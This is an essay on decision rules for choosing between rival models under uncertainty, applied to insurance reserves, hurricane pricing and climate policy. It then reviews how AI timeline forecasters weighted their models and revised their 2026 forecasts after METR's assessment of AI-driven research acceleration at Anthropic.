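Minimising expected cost requires a weight w on model B. Between 100 and 140, each extra unit of reserve costs 1 if A is right and saves 4 if B is right, so it is worth holding when 4w > 1 − w, or w > 0.2. The best reserve is 140 if w is above 0.2 and 100 if it is below.

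So the insurer may only need to know whether the weight is above or below a threshold. If one actuary would give model B 30% and another 60%, they don't need to settle the disagreement, because both weights lead to 140. The threshold is the cost of an idle unit divided by the sum of the two unit costs, and an insurer can usually estimate those costs better than the chance that a model is right. People deciding how to split effort between early and late AI can look for a similar threshold.

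The threshold doesn't help if the defensible weights run from 10% to 40%. It is also less sharp when the models forecast a spread of outcomes. If A and B have standard deviations of 10 and 15, as in the earlier reserve example, the cheapest reserve is the 80th percentile of the mixture. That reserve rises from 112 with a 10% weight on B to 120 with 20%, 134 with 30% and 144 with 50%.

The worst-case rule's answer depends on whether the insurer counts the claims, even though it can't influence them. Minimising the worst cost gives 140 with the claims included and 132 with only the penalties. When only the penalties count, the best possible cost is zero under both models, so minimising the worst cost is the same as minimising the worst regret. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, notes in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* that people sometimes confuse the two rules,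 although they agree only in special cases like this one.

### The worst case over a set of probabilities

Minimising the worst cost is a simple case of maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), derived from a list of axioms. The decision maker has a set C of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the action f that maximises

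min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where u measures how good an outcome is and E_P is the average under distribution P.

Two of the axioms matter most. Uncertainty aversion means that someone who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, since a mixture can hedge against not knowing the odds. Certainty independence means that mixing both gambles with the same sure payment doesn't change which one the person prefers.

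The theorem provides no method for choosing C, and in practice this choice determines the answer. If C contains every weight on model B from 0 to 10%, the rule gives a reserve of 100. If the range extends above 20%, the rule gives 140. The insurer must still choose the top of the range, which the rule then treats as if it were the weight the insurer had avoided naming.

A more modest rule prefers one action to another only if it does better under every distribution in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls such a preference "objectively rational" and treats maxmin as a way to complete it. In the reserve example, 140 is better than 150 and 100 is better than 90 under both models. The two models rank the reserves between 100 and 140 differently, so the rule narrows the choice to that range but no further. Anyone who accepts the list of models should accept this range.

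### Pricing hurricane insurance

Dietz and Niehörster apply a softer version of maxmin to insurance prices. For an insurer with no other business, the premium is

p = L + y × Z

where L is the expected annual loss averaged over the models, y is the cost of capital and Z is the capital that the insurer holds. Z is the smallest amount x for which

α × (highest estimate of P(loss > x)) + (1 − α) × (lowest estimate of P(loss > x)) ≤ θ

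where θ is the permitted chance of ruin. The parameter α is the insurer's attitude to ambiguity. At 1 it considers only the most pessimistic model, and Dietz and Niehörster define 0.5 as neutral.

They first priced wind cover for about five million Florida homes, using 15 models of hurricane activity, a ruin probability of 1 in 200 and a 10% cost of capital.

| Basis | Premium ($bn) |
|---|---|
| Lowest single model | 8.8 |
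| Equal mixture of the 15 models | 9.5 |
| Equal average of the 15 models' percentiles | 10.5 |
| α = 0.5 | 11.3 |
| α = 1 | 13.6 |
| Highest single model | 16.3 |

A fully ambiguity-averse insurer charges 20% more than a neutral one. Both common ways of blending models produce a premium below the neutral one, so Dietz and Niehörster conclude that blending can make an insurer price as if it liked ambiguity. They found the same pattern for 3,000 low-income homes in Dominica, where six models disagreed about how well the buildings would withstand wind. The fully averse premium there was 43% above the neutral one, and the mixture reached the neutral premium only when the most pessimistic model had more than 69% of the weight.

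These results depend heavily on what counts as neutral. An α of 0.5 gives the most pessimistic of the 15 Florida models half the weight in setting capital, while an equal mixture gives it a fifteenth. An insurer that believes in equal weights isn't seeking ambiguity when it uses them. The most pessimistic model was also an outlier. Without it, averaging percentiles gives a premium just above the neutral one, although the mixture still gives a premium below it.

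The description of the method is also ambiguous. The formula averages probabilities, but the explanation describes averaging losses, which can give a much smaller reserve, as it did for models A and B earlier.

With only two models, α works exactly like a weight on the worse one. Dietz and Niehörster acknowledge this but argue that a weight expresses a belief, while α expresses a preference. That is an advantage of α, because an insurer can legitimately choose its preferences. But they found no direct evidence of which values of α insurers use, and suggest that an insurer try several and see which premiums it finds reasonable.

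### Smooth ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a rule in 2005 that falls between expected cost and the worst case. The decision maker works out the expected utility of an action under each model, then averages these figures after bending them with a curve φ:

V = φ⁻¹( Σ μᵢ φ( Eᵢ[u] ) )

Here μᵢ is the weight on model i. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. The more sharply φ curves, the more the models that predict poor outcomes count, and in the limit only the worst one counts.

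A common choice is φ(t) = −exp(−ζt), where ζ sets the strength of the aversion. If ζ is 0.01 in the reserve example, the insurer regards an even chance, across models, of a total cost of 100 or 200 as equivalent to a certain cost of 162. Its best reserve is then

R = 140 − ln( (1 − w) / 4w ) / 5ζ

as long as this lies between 100 and 140.

| Weight on B | Reserve that minimises expected cost | Reserve with ζ = 0.01 |
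|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 109 |
| 10% | 100 | 124 |
| 15% | 100 | 133 |
| Above 20% | 140 | 140 |

A small error in the weight no longer moves the reserve from one extreme to the other. But the rule still needs the weights, and now also needs ζ. It suits an insurer that has rough weights and distrusts them, but does little for one that has none. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) treats μᵢ as the probability that model i is the best approximation, as Musson does with logic trees. It treats the curvature of φ as doubt about those probabilities.

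### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage put forward the regret rule in 1951, and Manski has since applied it to several areas of public policy. Writing C(a, M) for the cost of action a under model M, the rule chooses the action that minimises

max over M of [ C(a, M) − min over b of C(b, M) ]

where b runs over all the available actions. It needs no weights, and it is usually less extreme than the worst-case rule because it also counts the cost of excessive caution.

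Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, recommend minimax regret for climate policy because they see no credible basis for weighting climate models. They also discount a popular argument for averaging, that the squared error of an average forecast never exceeds the average squared error of the individual forecasts. This follows from algebra, so it isn't evidence that the weights are right.

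The main objection to the rule is that an option nobody takes can change the choice between the others. Suppose a reinsurer offers the insurer an all-or-nothing contract that would make its total cost 200 if A is right and 100 if B is right. The lowest possible cost under B falls from 140 to 100, so every reserve has 40 more regret under B. The reserve with the smallest maximum regret rises from 132 to 140, where the regret is 40 under either model. The contract has a maximum regret of 100, so the insurer turns it down, but it holds 8 more in reserve because of the offer. A defender can reply that regret measures missed opportunities, and the contract is one. Even so, two insurers with the same models and costs could hold different reserves because one of them had received a quote.

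The regret reserve also depends on both the most optimistic and the most pessimistic model. Adding a model with claims of 200 raises the regret reserve from 132 to 180 and the worst-case reserve from 140 to 200. Adding a model with claims of 50 instead cuts the regret reserve from 132 to 122 but leaves the worst-case reserve at 140. An insurer using the regret rule therefore has to check its most optimistic model as carefully as its most pessimistic one.

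Making mistakes cheaper helps the insurer whichever rule it uses. If a credit line cut the cost of a missing unit from 4 to 1, the largest regret would fall from 32 to 20. *Managing uncertainty* (2020), by a working party of British actuaries (Kaye, Smith and colleagues), similarly recommends concentrating on adaptability when nobody can quantify a problem.

### Regret across six climate models

In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) treated the discount rate as uncertain too. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a planner marks down future costs and benefits, and economists disagree about it partly for ethical reasons. Combining six climate models with seven rates from 1% to 7% gave 42 states of the world. For each state, they calculated the policy, or path of emission cuts,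 that minimises the discounted total of abatement costs and climate damage. They then calculated the regret of each of the 42 policies, and of doing nothing, in every state.

These are the results for policies designed around one of the models, from the French IPSL centre, with middle values for the costs of abatement and damage:

| Discount rate behind the policy | Largest regret (in the study's cost units) |
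|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 |
| 2% | 0.27 |
| 3% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 2.85 |
| 7% | 5.13 |
| No abatement | 44.2 |

The 2% policy in this table had the smallest maximum regret of all 43. DeCanio and colleagues repeated the analysis for nine combinations of abatement cost and damage, and a 2% policy was best every time, although the climate model behind it varied. In seven of the nine combinations, warming peaked below 2°C even if the most sensitive model was right. They present this as a new reason to use a low discount rate.

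The case against delaying abatement is strong here, but the 2% figure depends heavily on the lowest discount rate included. Regrets are much larger at low rates because distant damage counts for more. If the most sensitive model is right, doing nothing has a regret of 44.2 at a rate of 1%, 7.4 at 2% and 2.1 at 3%. DeCanio and colleagues chose 1% as a stand-in for zero because their optimisation has no solution at zero. If we remove the states with a 1% rate from their published table of regrets, the same rule selects a policy based on 3%, with a largest regret of 0.13.

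They also compared only policies that are optimal in one of the 42 states, to keep the calculation manageable. In the reserve example, this would mean comparing 100 with 140 and never considering 132. A compromise path might have had a smaller maximum regret than any they tested. The policies also rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air on a scale they call highly speculative.

### When every model may be wrong

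All of these rules assume that the list of models is complete. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. It distinguishes structured models, which have a scientific or other substantive motivation, from unstructured ones, which are all other probability distributions. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes structured models as those a decision maker "is prepared to defend on substantive grounds".

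Their rule evaluates an action f by

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }

where Q is the set of structured models, p is any distribution at all, and R is relative entropy. Unlike the earlier worst-case margins, this rule has no fixed radius, but a distribution counts for less the further it is from the nearest structured model. A smaller λ means more fear that the models are wrong. As λ grows without limit, the rule becomes maxmin over the structured models.

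When u is minus the cost, the calculation reduces to scoring each structured model by

λ × ln E_q[ exp(cost / λ) ]

and choosing the action whose highest score is lowest. If a model forecasts exactly 100, every other distribution is infinitely far from it, so the rule has no effect on the simple reserve example. With standard deviations of 10 for A and 15 for B, the reserves are:

| λ | Reserve |
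|---|---|
| Infinite (maxmin) | 153 |
| 100 | 156 |
| 50 | 160 |
| 20 | 173 |

This is a principled way to go beyond the worst model on the list, but the theory does not determine the value of λ. Ghirri and colleagues write that sensible values depend on the scale and spread of the outcomes and are hard to interpret, so they report results for a wide range of λ instead of choosing one.

Their application combines five models of the economy and energy system with two views of climate damage, one in which warming lowers output and one in which it slows growth. For each of the ten combinations, they estimate the value of world output, net of costs and damage, under carbon budgets from 750 to 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

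Maxmin led to a looser carbon budget than an equal-weight average did. One of the five economic models, AIM, projects much higher abatement costs than the others, so the worst case was an expensive transition rather than severe warming. Caution about models can therefore lead to a looser climate policy. Concern that all the models are wrong led to tighter budgets than maxmin, and at its strongest to net-zero emissions by 2050, because estimates of damage become much more uncertain as warming increases. When Ghirri and colleagues fixed the damage estimates at their central values, the recommended policy became noticeably looser. Their result therefore depends on how wide the structured models already make the range of damage, which is one of the most disputed parts of climate economics.

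### Wider sets for higher stakes

The rules so far use the same set of models whether the decision is trivial or could bankrupt the company. Brian Hill's confidence approach, published in 2013, uses more models when the stakes are higher. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg apply it to hurricane insurance in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*.

The modelling firm RMS forecasts hurricane landfalls with 13 models. Some extrapolate from past landfalls, while others forecast storms in the Atlantic and then estimate how many will reach the coast. Some include sea temperatures in the Indian and Pacific oceans. The models also differ in how they explain the quiet 1970s and 1980s. Quiet years could return if the cause was a natural cycle, but may not if it was particles in the atmosphere. RMS uses a weighted average of the models. Roussos and colleagues object that an average hides how much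 the models' forecasts differ, and that the weights are based on about 300 recorded storms, only a third of them major. Some insurers privately share these doubts and multiply the average by a safety factor that nobody can justify.

The confidence approach replaces that factor with four steps. The insurer arranges the models' estimates into nested ranges, starting with the best-supported model and adding the others in order. It groups the ranges into levels of confidence, since a wider range is more likely to contain the truth. It then rates the stakes of the decision from 0 to 1 and uses a schedule it set in advance to find the confidence level those stakes require. Finally, it applies a rule such as maxmin to the narrowest range at that level.

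Roussos and colleagues illustrate this with ten invented models and a contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. The capital behind the contract costs $5,000 a year. The insurer has no other business, so they rate the stakes at 0.75, in the middle row of this table:

| Stakes | Models included | Probability of a strike | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Best one | 0.70% | $5,700 |
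| 0.6 to 0.9 | Best five | 0.68% to 0.76% | $5,760 |
| Above 0.9 | Best nine | 0.61% to 0.91% | $5,910 |

A skill-weighted average of all ten models gives a price of $5,720, and doubling the average probability for safety gives $6,440. The differences look small because capital makes up most of the price. If 20 such contracts shared the capital, the prices would be $970 for the average, $1,010 for the confidence approach and $1,690 for the doubled average.

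The approach needs only a ranking of the models, so the insurer doesn't have to defend giving one a weight of 24% and another 21%. It also keeps the insurer consistent, because the same schedule links stakes to confidence in every decision. In the reserve example, an insurer that trusts model A more would hold 100 when little is at stake and 140 when a shortfall could ruin it.

The boundaries between levels still require judgement. Roussos and colleagues first put the eighth model at the edge of the high-confidence group, then moved the boundary because its builders had designed it for another region. That was sensible, but an insurer could also move a boundary to get a lower price. Stakes also depend on what counts as one decision. An insurer that sells 10,000 hurricane policies one at a time should rate the stakes of the whole portfolio, because a single error in the model would affect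 every policy. If it rated each policy separately, it could call each one low-stakes and use the narrowest range for all of them.

If the insurer can't rank the models, Roussos and colleagues suggest ordering them by distance from a central estimate, or using their full range if there is no credible centre. Some climate scientists think their own models have no credible centre, and that the full range shows only the minimum uncertainty. Even that range would then deserve low confidence, and a high-stakes decision would need a wider one, with little evidence to show how much wider.

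## How rival AI timeline models have been weighted, and how they fared

AI forecasters have no record of past arrivals to score their models against, because each milestone arrives only once and the most important ones are still to come. They weight the models by judgement instead. One group, the AI Futures Project, has published its methods, adjustments and mistakes in unusual detail.

### Early models and their weights

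Several early models assumed that AI would match people once computers had about as much processing power as a brain. Hans Moravec used this approach in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, allowed for improving algorithms, and got a median date of 2050.

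In 2023 staff at the research group Epoch AI reviewed the published forecasts and gave them subjective weights. They found Cotra's the most convincing of the models based on the inputs to AI development. Among models that use base rates, they preferred one by Tom Davidson with a median after 2100. The two models' medians were half a century apart, so any combined date depended mainly on the weight given to each approach.

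New data later moved some of these dates a long way. Davidson's next model predicted 2040 when he built it. Computing power and algorithms then advanced faster than he expected, and with updated figures for both, the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Four forecasts in a year

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasts use two main milestones. The first, the Automated Coder, is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The second, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

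These are the median dates of two of its forecasters:

| Forecast published | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

The December 2025 dates were a big change in the other direction. The AI Futures Project's new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Most of the shift came from changes to the modelling, not new evidence. In particular, the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

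Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes, but the size of the last revision is harder to excuse. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. Three months later, he thought a harder milestone would probably arrive by the end of 2027.

### Three methods in August 2026

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) used three methods to forecast when the Automated Coder milestone will be reached. Each method estimates the "effective compute" the milestone requires, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The AI Futures Model then calculates when a company will have that much.

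The first method uses the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The time horizon is how long a person would take to do the coding tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecaster extends the trend until it reaches the horizon an Automated Coder would need. Nobody knows what that horizon is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He put the time horizon's doubling time at four months, so on a steady exponential trend this change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

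The revenue method starts from the leading AI developer's revenue, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many test results. The forecasters extended this relationship and guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. But revenue also depends on other things, such as how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and assumed a current rate of five to seven times a year.

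The third method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The forecasters gave this method the most weight because the uplift an Automated Coder implies is clearer than the time horizon or revenue it implies, and because they expect uplift to grow closer to exponentially than the time horizon. But uplift is harder to measure than the time horizon, and most estimates of it come from asking people how much faster they work.

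Each forecaster chose weights for the three methods, and the model combined the results as a mixture. The weights mattered little because the methods gave very similar dates. The median of a mixture lies between the lowest and highest medians of its parts, so when those medians are close together, changing the weights can't move it far.

### From 2x to 20x

The uplift calculation is simple enough to do by hand. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the AI Futures Project assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, V is the uplift at the milestone and D is the doubling time of the excess, the wait is

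D × log₂( (V − 1) / (U − 1) )

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x today, 20x at the Automated Coder milestone, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1x. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the growth takes about 15 months and the Automated Coder arrives in November 2027.

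The alternative doubling time of 3.5 months comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in about seven months, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold and doubled roughly every two months. The later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's usual trend, and correcting for that gives 3.5 months. The two surveys aren't quite comparable, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo used five months partly out of deference to other researchers, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

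The inputs matter to very different degrees:

| Uplift today | Uplift at the milestone | Months if the excess doubles every 5 months | Months if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 21 | 15 |
| 2x | 32x | 25 | 17 |
| 4x | 20x | 13 | 9 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 33 | 23 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 44 | 31 |

The second row uses the uplift that the full AI Futures Model implies at the milestone. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20x because AIs can do coding tasks less efficiently than people do. This choice changes the date by four months at most, which supports the claim that the uplift set for the milestone is not the main problem. The estimate of today's uplift matters more. The 4x in the table comes from Anthropic's staff survey, while METR measured 1.04x to 1.2x in a study of developers. METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take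 part. Depending on the estimate used for today's uplift, the milestone is anywhere from nine months to almost four years away if the trend continues.

The full model also lets AI speed up its own development, varies the growth of computing power over time, and lets the doubling time shrink as the milestone approaches.

### Margins for unknown mistakes

The forecasters did not simply adopt the model's dates. Each of them adjusted the output for things it left out, which is a margin set by judgement. Lifland and colleagues published these final forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

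| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland set his forecast later than the model's, mainly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes, and partly because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had also chosen a later date than the model behind *AI 2027*. That model gave him December 2028 for a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder, but he chose 2030, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. This gave him some reason to adjust again, though he adjusted less for the new model because his team had tested it more thoroughly.

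Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident. It gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035, and he lowered these chances to 60% and 80%. A forecaster would get roughly the same result by giving "none of these" a weight of 11% to 14% and assuming that the milestone arrives after 2035 in that case.

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident than the model because the three methods agreed. A fourth check came from the AI Futures Project, which had compared events with *AI 2027* and judged that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. In the scenario, the milestone arrives about 1.75 years after April 2025. At 75% of that speed it would take 2.3 years and arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would take 2.9 years and arrive in early 2028. He moved his date one month earlier as a result.

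Halstead and Lifland, the two forecasters who made an allowance for unknown mistakes, both moved the milestone later. Halstead also listed reasons it might come sooner, including tests in which a recent AI system matched experts at choosing research directions, but neither forecaster widened the forecast in both directions. An unknown mistake can make a timeline model's forecast too late as easily as too early, unless the forecaster has a reason to expect one kind of error more. Lifland's reason was mostly the record of a single earlier model.

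### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

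The public evidence for this is mostly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4, which falls below the 95% interval. The first range covers the error in fitting one trend, which is parameter risk. The second is closer to model risk, and it extends much further down. To explain the 1.4, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

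The data also allow for disagreement about the shape of the trend. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability. On three, the best fit was two straight lines, with the steeper one for models that reason step by step before answering. Several accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The fourth measure did not accelerate.

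METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted version.

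The AI Futures Project needed a figure for the speed-up due to AI alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it at 1.7x. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. The figure is sensitive to both of METR's estimates:

| Total acceleration | Speed-up if AI causes 80% of it | Speed-up if AI causes 50% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
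| 1.9x | 1.7x | 1.5x |
| 2.8x | 2.4x | 1.9x |

Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November 2026. The forecasters concluded that the model was wrong, although events this unlikely sometimes happen even when a model is right. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. The AI-driven speed-up, which had been running behind *AI 2027*, was now five months ahead of it.

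Some of the evidence had been available earlier. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, noted that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He argued that coding agents had therefore more than doubled what each researcher achieved, although some of his colleagues disagreed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, six weeks before the METR assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who made a big revision in November should have made most of it sooner.

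### Filtering the model's runs

The AI Futures Model forecasts by running thousands of simulations, each with different values for its uncertain parameters. To take account of the new evidence quickly, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched the estimated speed-up, without changing the model or its parameter ranges. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs reached a 1.7x speed-up by November 2026.

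In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. AI in these runs tends to be already good at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates became later because this removed runs in which the speed-up was growing faster than the two estimates imply.

They compared the result with several simpler methods:

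| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, 1.7x in November 2026 only | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
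| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

Filtering is a crude form of Bayesian updating that treats the whole surprise as parameter risk. If the acceleration came from something the model leaves out, the surviving runs reach 1.7x for the wrong reasons, and their later paths are no guide to the future.

It also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose a forecaster accepted the 4% probability that the true speed-up was at least 1.7x, and thought METR was ten times as likely to report what it did if the speed-up was that large as if it was lower. The odds would rise from 1:24 to 10:24, which is a probability of only 29%. To raise the probability to 50%, METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely under the higher speed-up.

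That calculation shows the harm done by trusting the August model too much. If the forecaster had allowed a 20% chance that the model was wrong, and in that case a 30% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more, the starting probability would have been 9% instead of 4%. The same evidence would have raised it to 50%. These numbers are invented, but the forecasters presumably reasoned similarly, since they abandoned the model's 4% as soon as they saw good evidence against it.

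### Why agreement between the methods did not help

In August, Lifland and colleagues called the agreement between the three methods "somewhat encouraging". Kokotajlo went a little further and called the methods independent. They were independent in that nobody had adjusted one to match another, but they had a lot in common.

All three methods used the AI Futures Model. They set the endpoint differently but relied on the same assumptions about how computing power would grow and how much AI would speed up research along the way. The METR assessment contradicted the assumption about research speedup, and neither changing the weights on the methods nor adding a fourth method based on the same model would have corrected it. The comparison with *AI 2027* came from outside the model, but it measured the average pace of progress since April 2025, so it was slow to reflect a recent acceleration.

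The same people also chose the parameters for every method. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. The one exception was Lifland, who had seen the simple uplift model's predictions before he set his uplift parameters.

Each forecaster's three methods gave similar dates, but the final medians of Kokotajlo and Lifland were more than two years apart. Anyone who saw only one forecaster's methods would have underestimated the disagreement between forecasters.

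The November methods agree with one another about as well as the August ones did, and they depend even more on one source, Anthropic, which supplied both the automation figures and the test scores from which METR calculated the acceleration. If Anthropic's data is misleading in some way, most of the dates in the table above will be wrong in the same direction. The method that gives the latest date, mid-2028, relies on self-reported uplift, which the forecasters suspect is too high. They also describe their analysis of why the August model failed as highly preliminary.

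### How much faster are researchers working?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the speed of overall progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times faster. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Finally, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

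The economist Karthik Tadepalli finds such figures implausible. He first published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind in Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He works from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Making researchers seven times faster multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or 2.9. Losing 91% of research compute divides progress by about the same amount. So if researchers are seven times faster, Anthropic should be willing to give up 91% of its research compute to keep its best AI models, but Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 30%. By the same formula, that implies each researcher is only 1.3 times faster, and progress as a whole about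 1.1 times faster.

Asking people about trade-offs is probably more reliable than asking how many times faster they feel. But OpenAI's researchers compared the best current AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI, so their answer leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave them. They also work for a different company from the one METR examined.

Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers have become faster has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to below 50%. With a total acceleration of 1.9x, that would put the AI-driven speed-up below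 about 1.5x.

This would weaken the November forecast without restoring the August one. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026, so a figure near the top of Tadepalli's range would still have been a surprise. It would also matter for later progress, because a company can't keep buying computing power as quickly as software can improve. But if AI is the reason for the extra experiments, it is partly responsible for the progress they bring. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 50% may differ partly because METR and Tadepalli were answering different questions.

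### Disputes about what comes after

Tadepalli also points out that METR's evidence concerns AI research, where many tasks have clear answers. People who expect general superhuman AI to take decades often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but they doubt that this will quickly lead to superhuman ability in other fields, where data is slow and expensive to collect. Nothing METR found at Anthropic bears on that step. The objection therefore counts against the forecast for AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything, but not against that of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

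He also mentions Google DeepMind, which he and many others had stopped counting as a leader. It caught up on public benchmarks in the second half of 2026, though its reported automation of research looks more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic. If AI-driven research were already the decisive advantage, a company that had fallen behind should have found it harder to catch up. This is weak evidence, because the companies' unreleased models may still differ greatly in capability.

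Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the November change but accepts only part of it. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that a small difference in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the date a lot.

The futurist Ramez Naam argued more broadly against a runaway "intelligence explosion" in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). His essay appeared in September, so it doesn't respond to METR's evidence, but it shows that informed people still disagreed about whether self-improving AI would take off at all, whereas the AI Futures Project's three methods differed only on when one milestone would arrive.

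Academics have given much later dates. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a set year or the year that matched a set probability.
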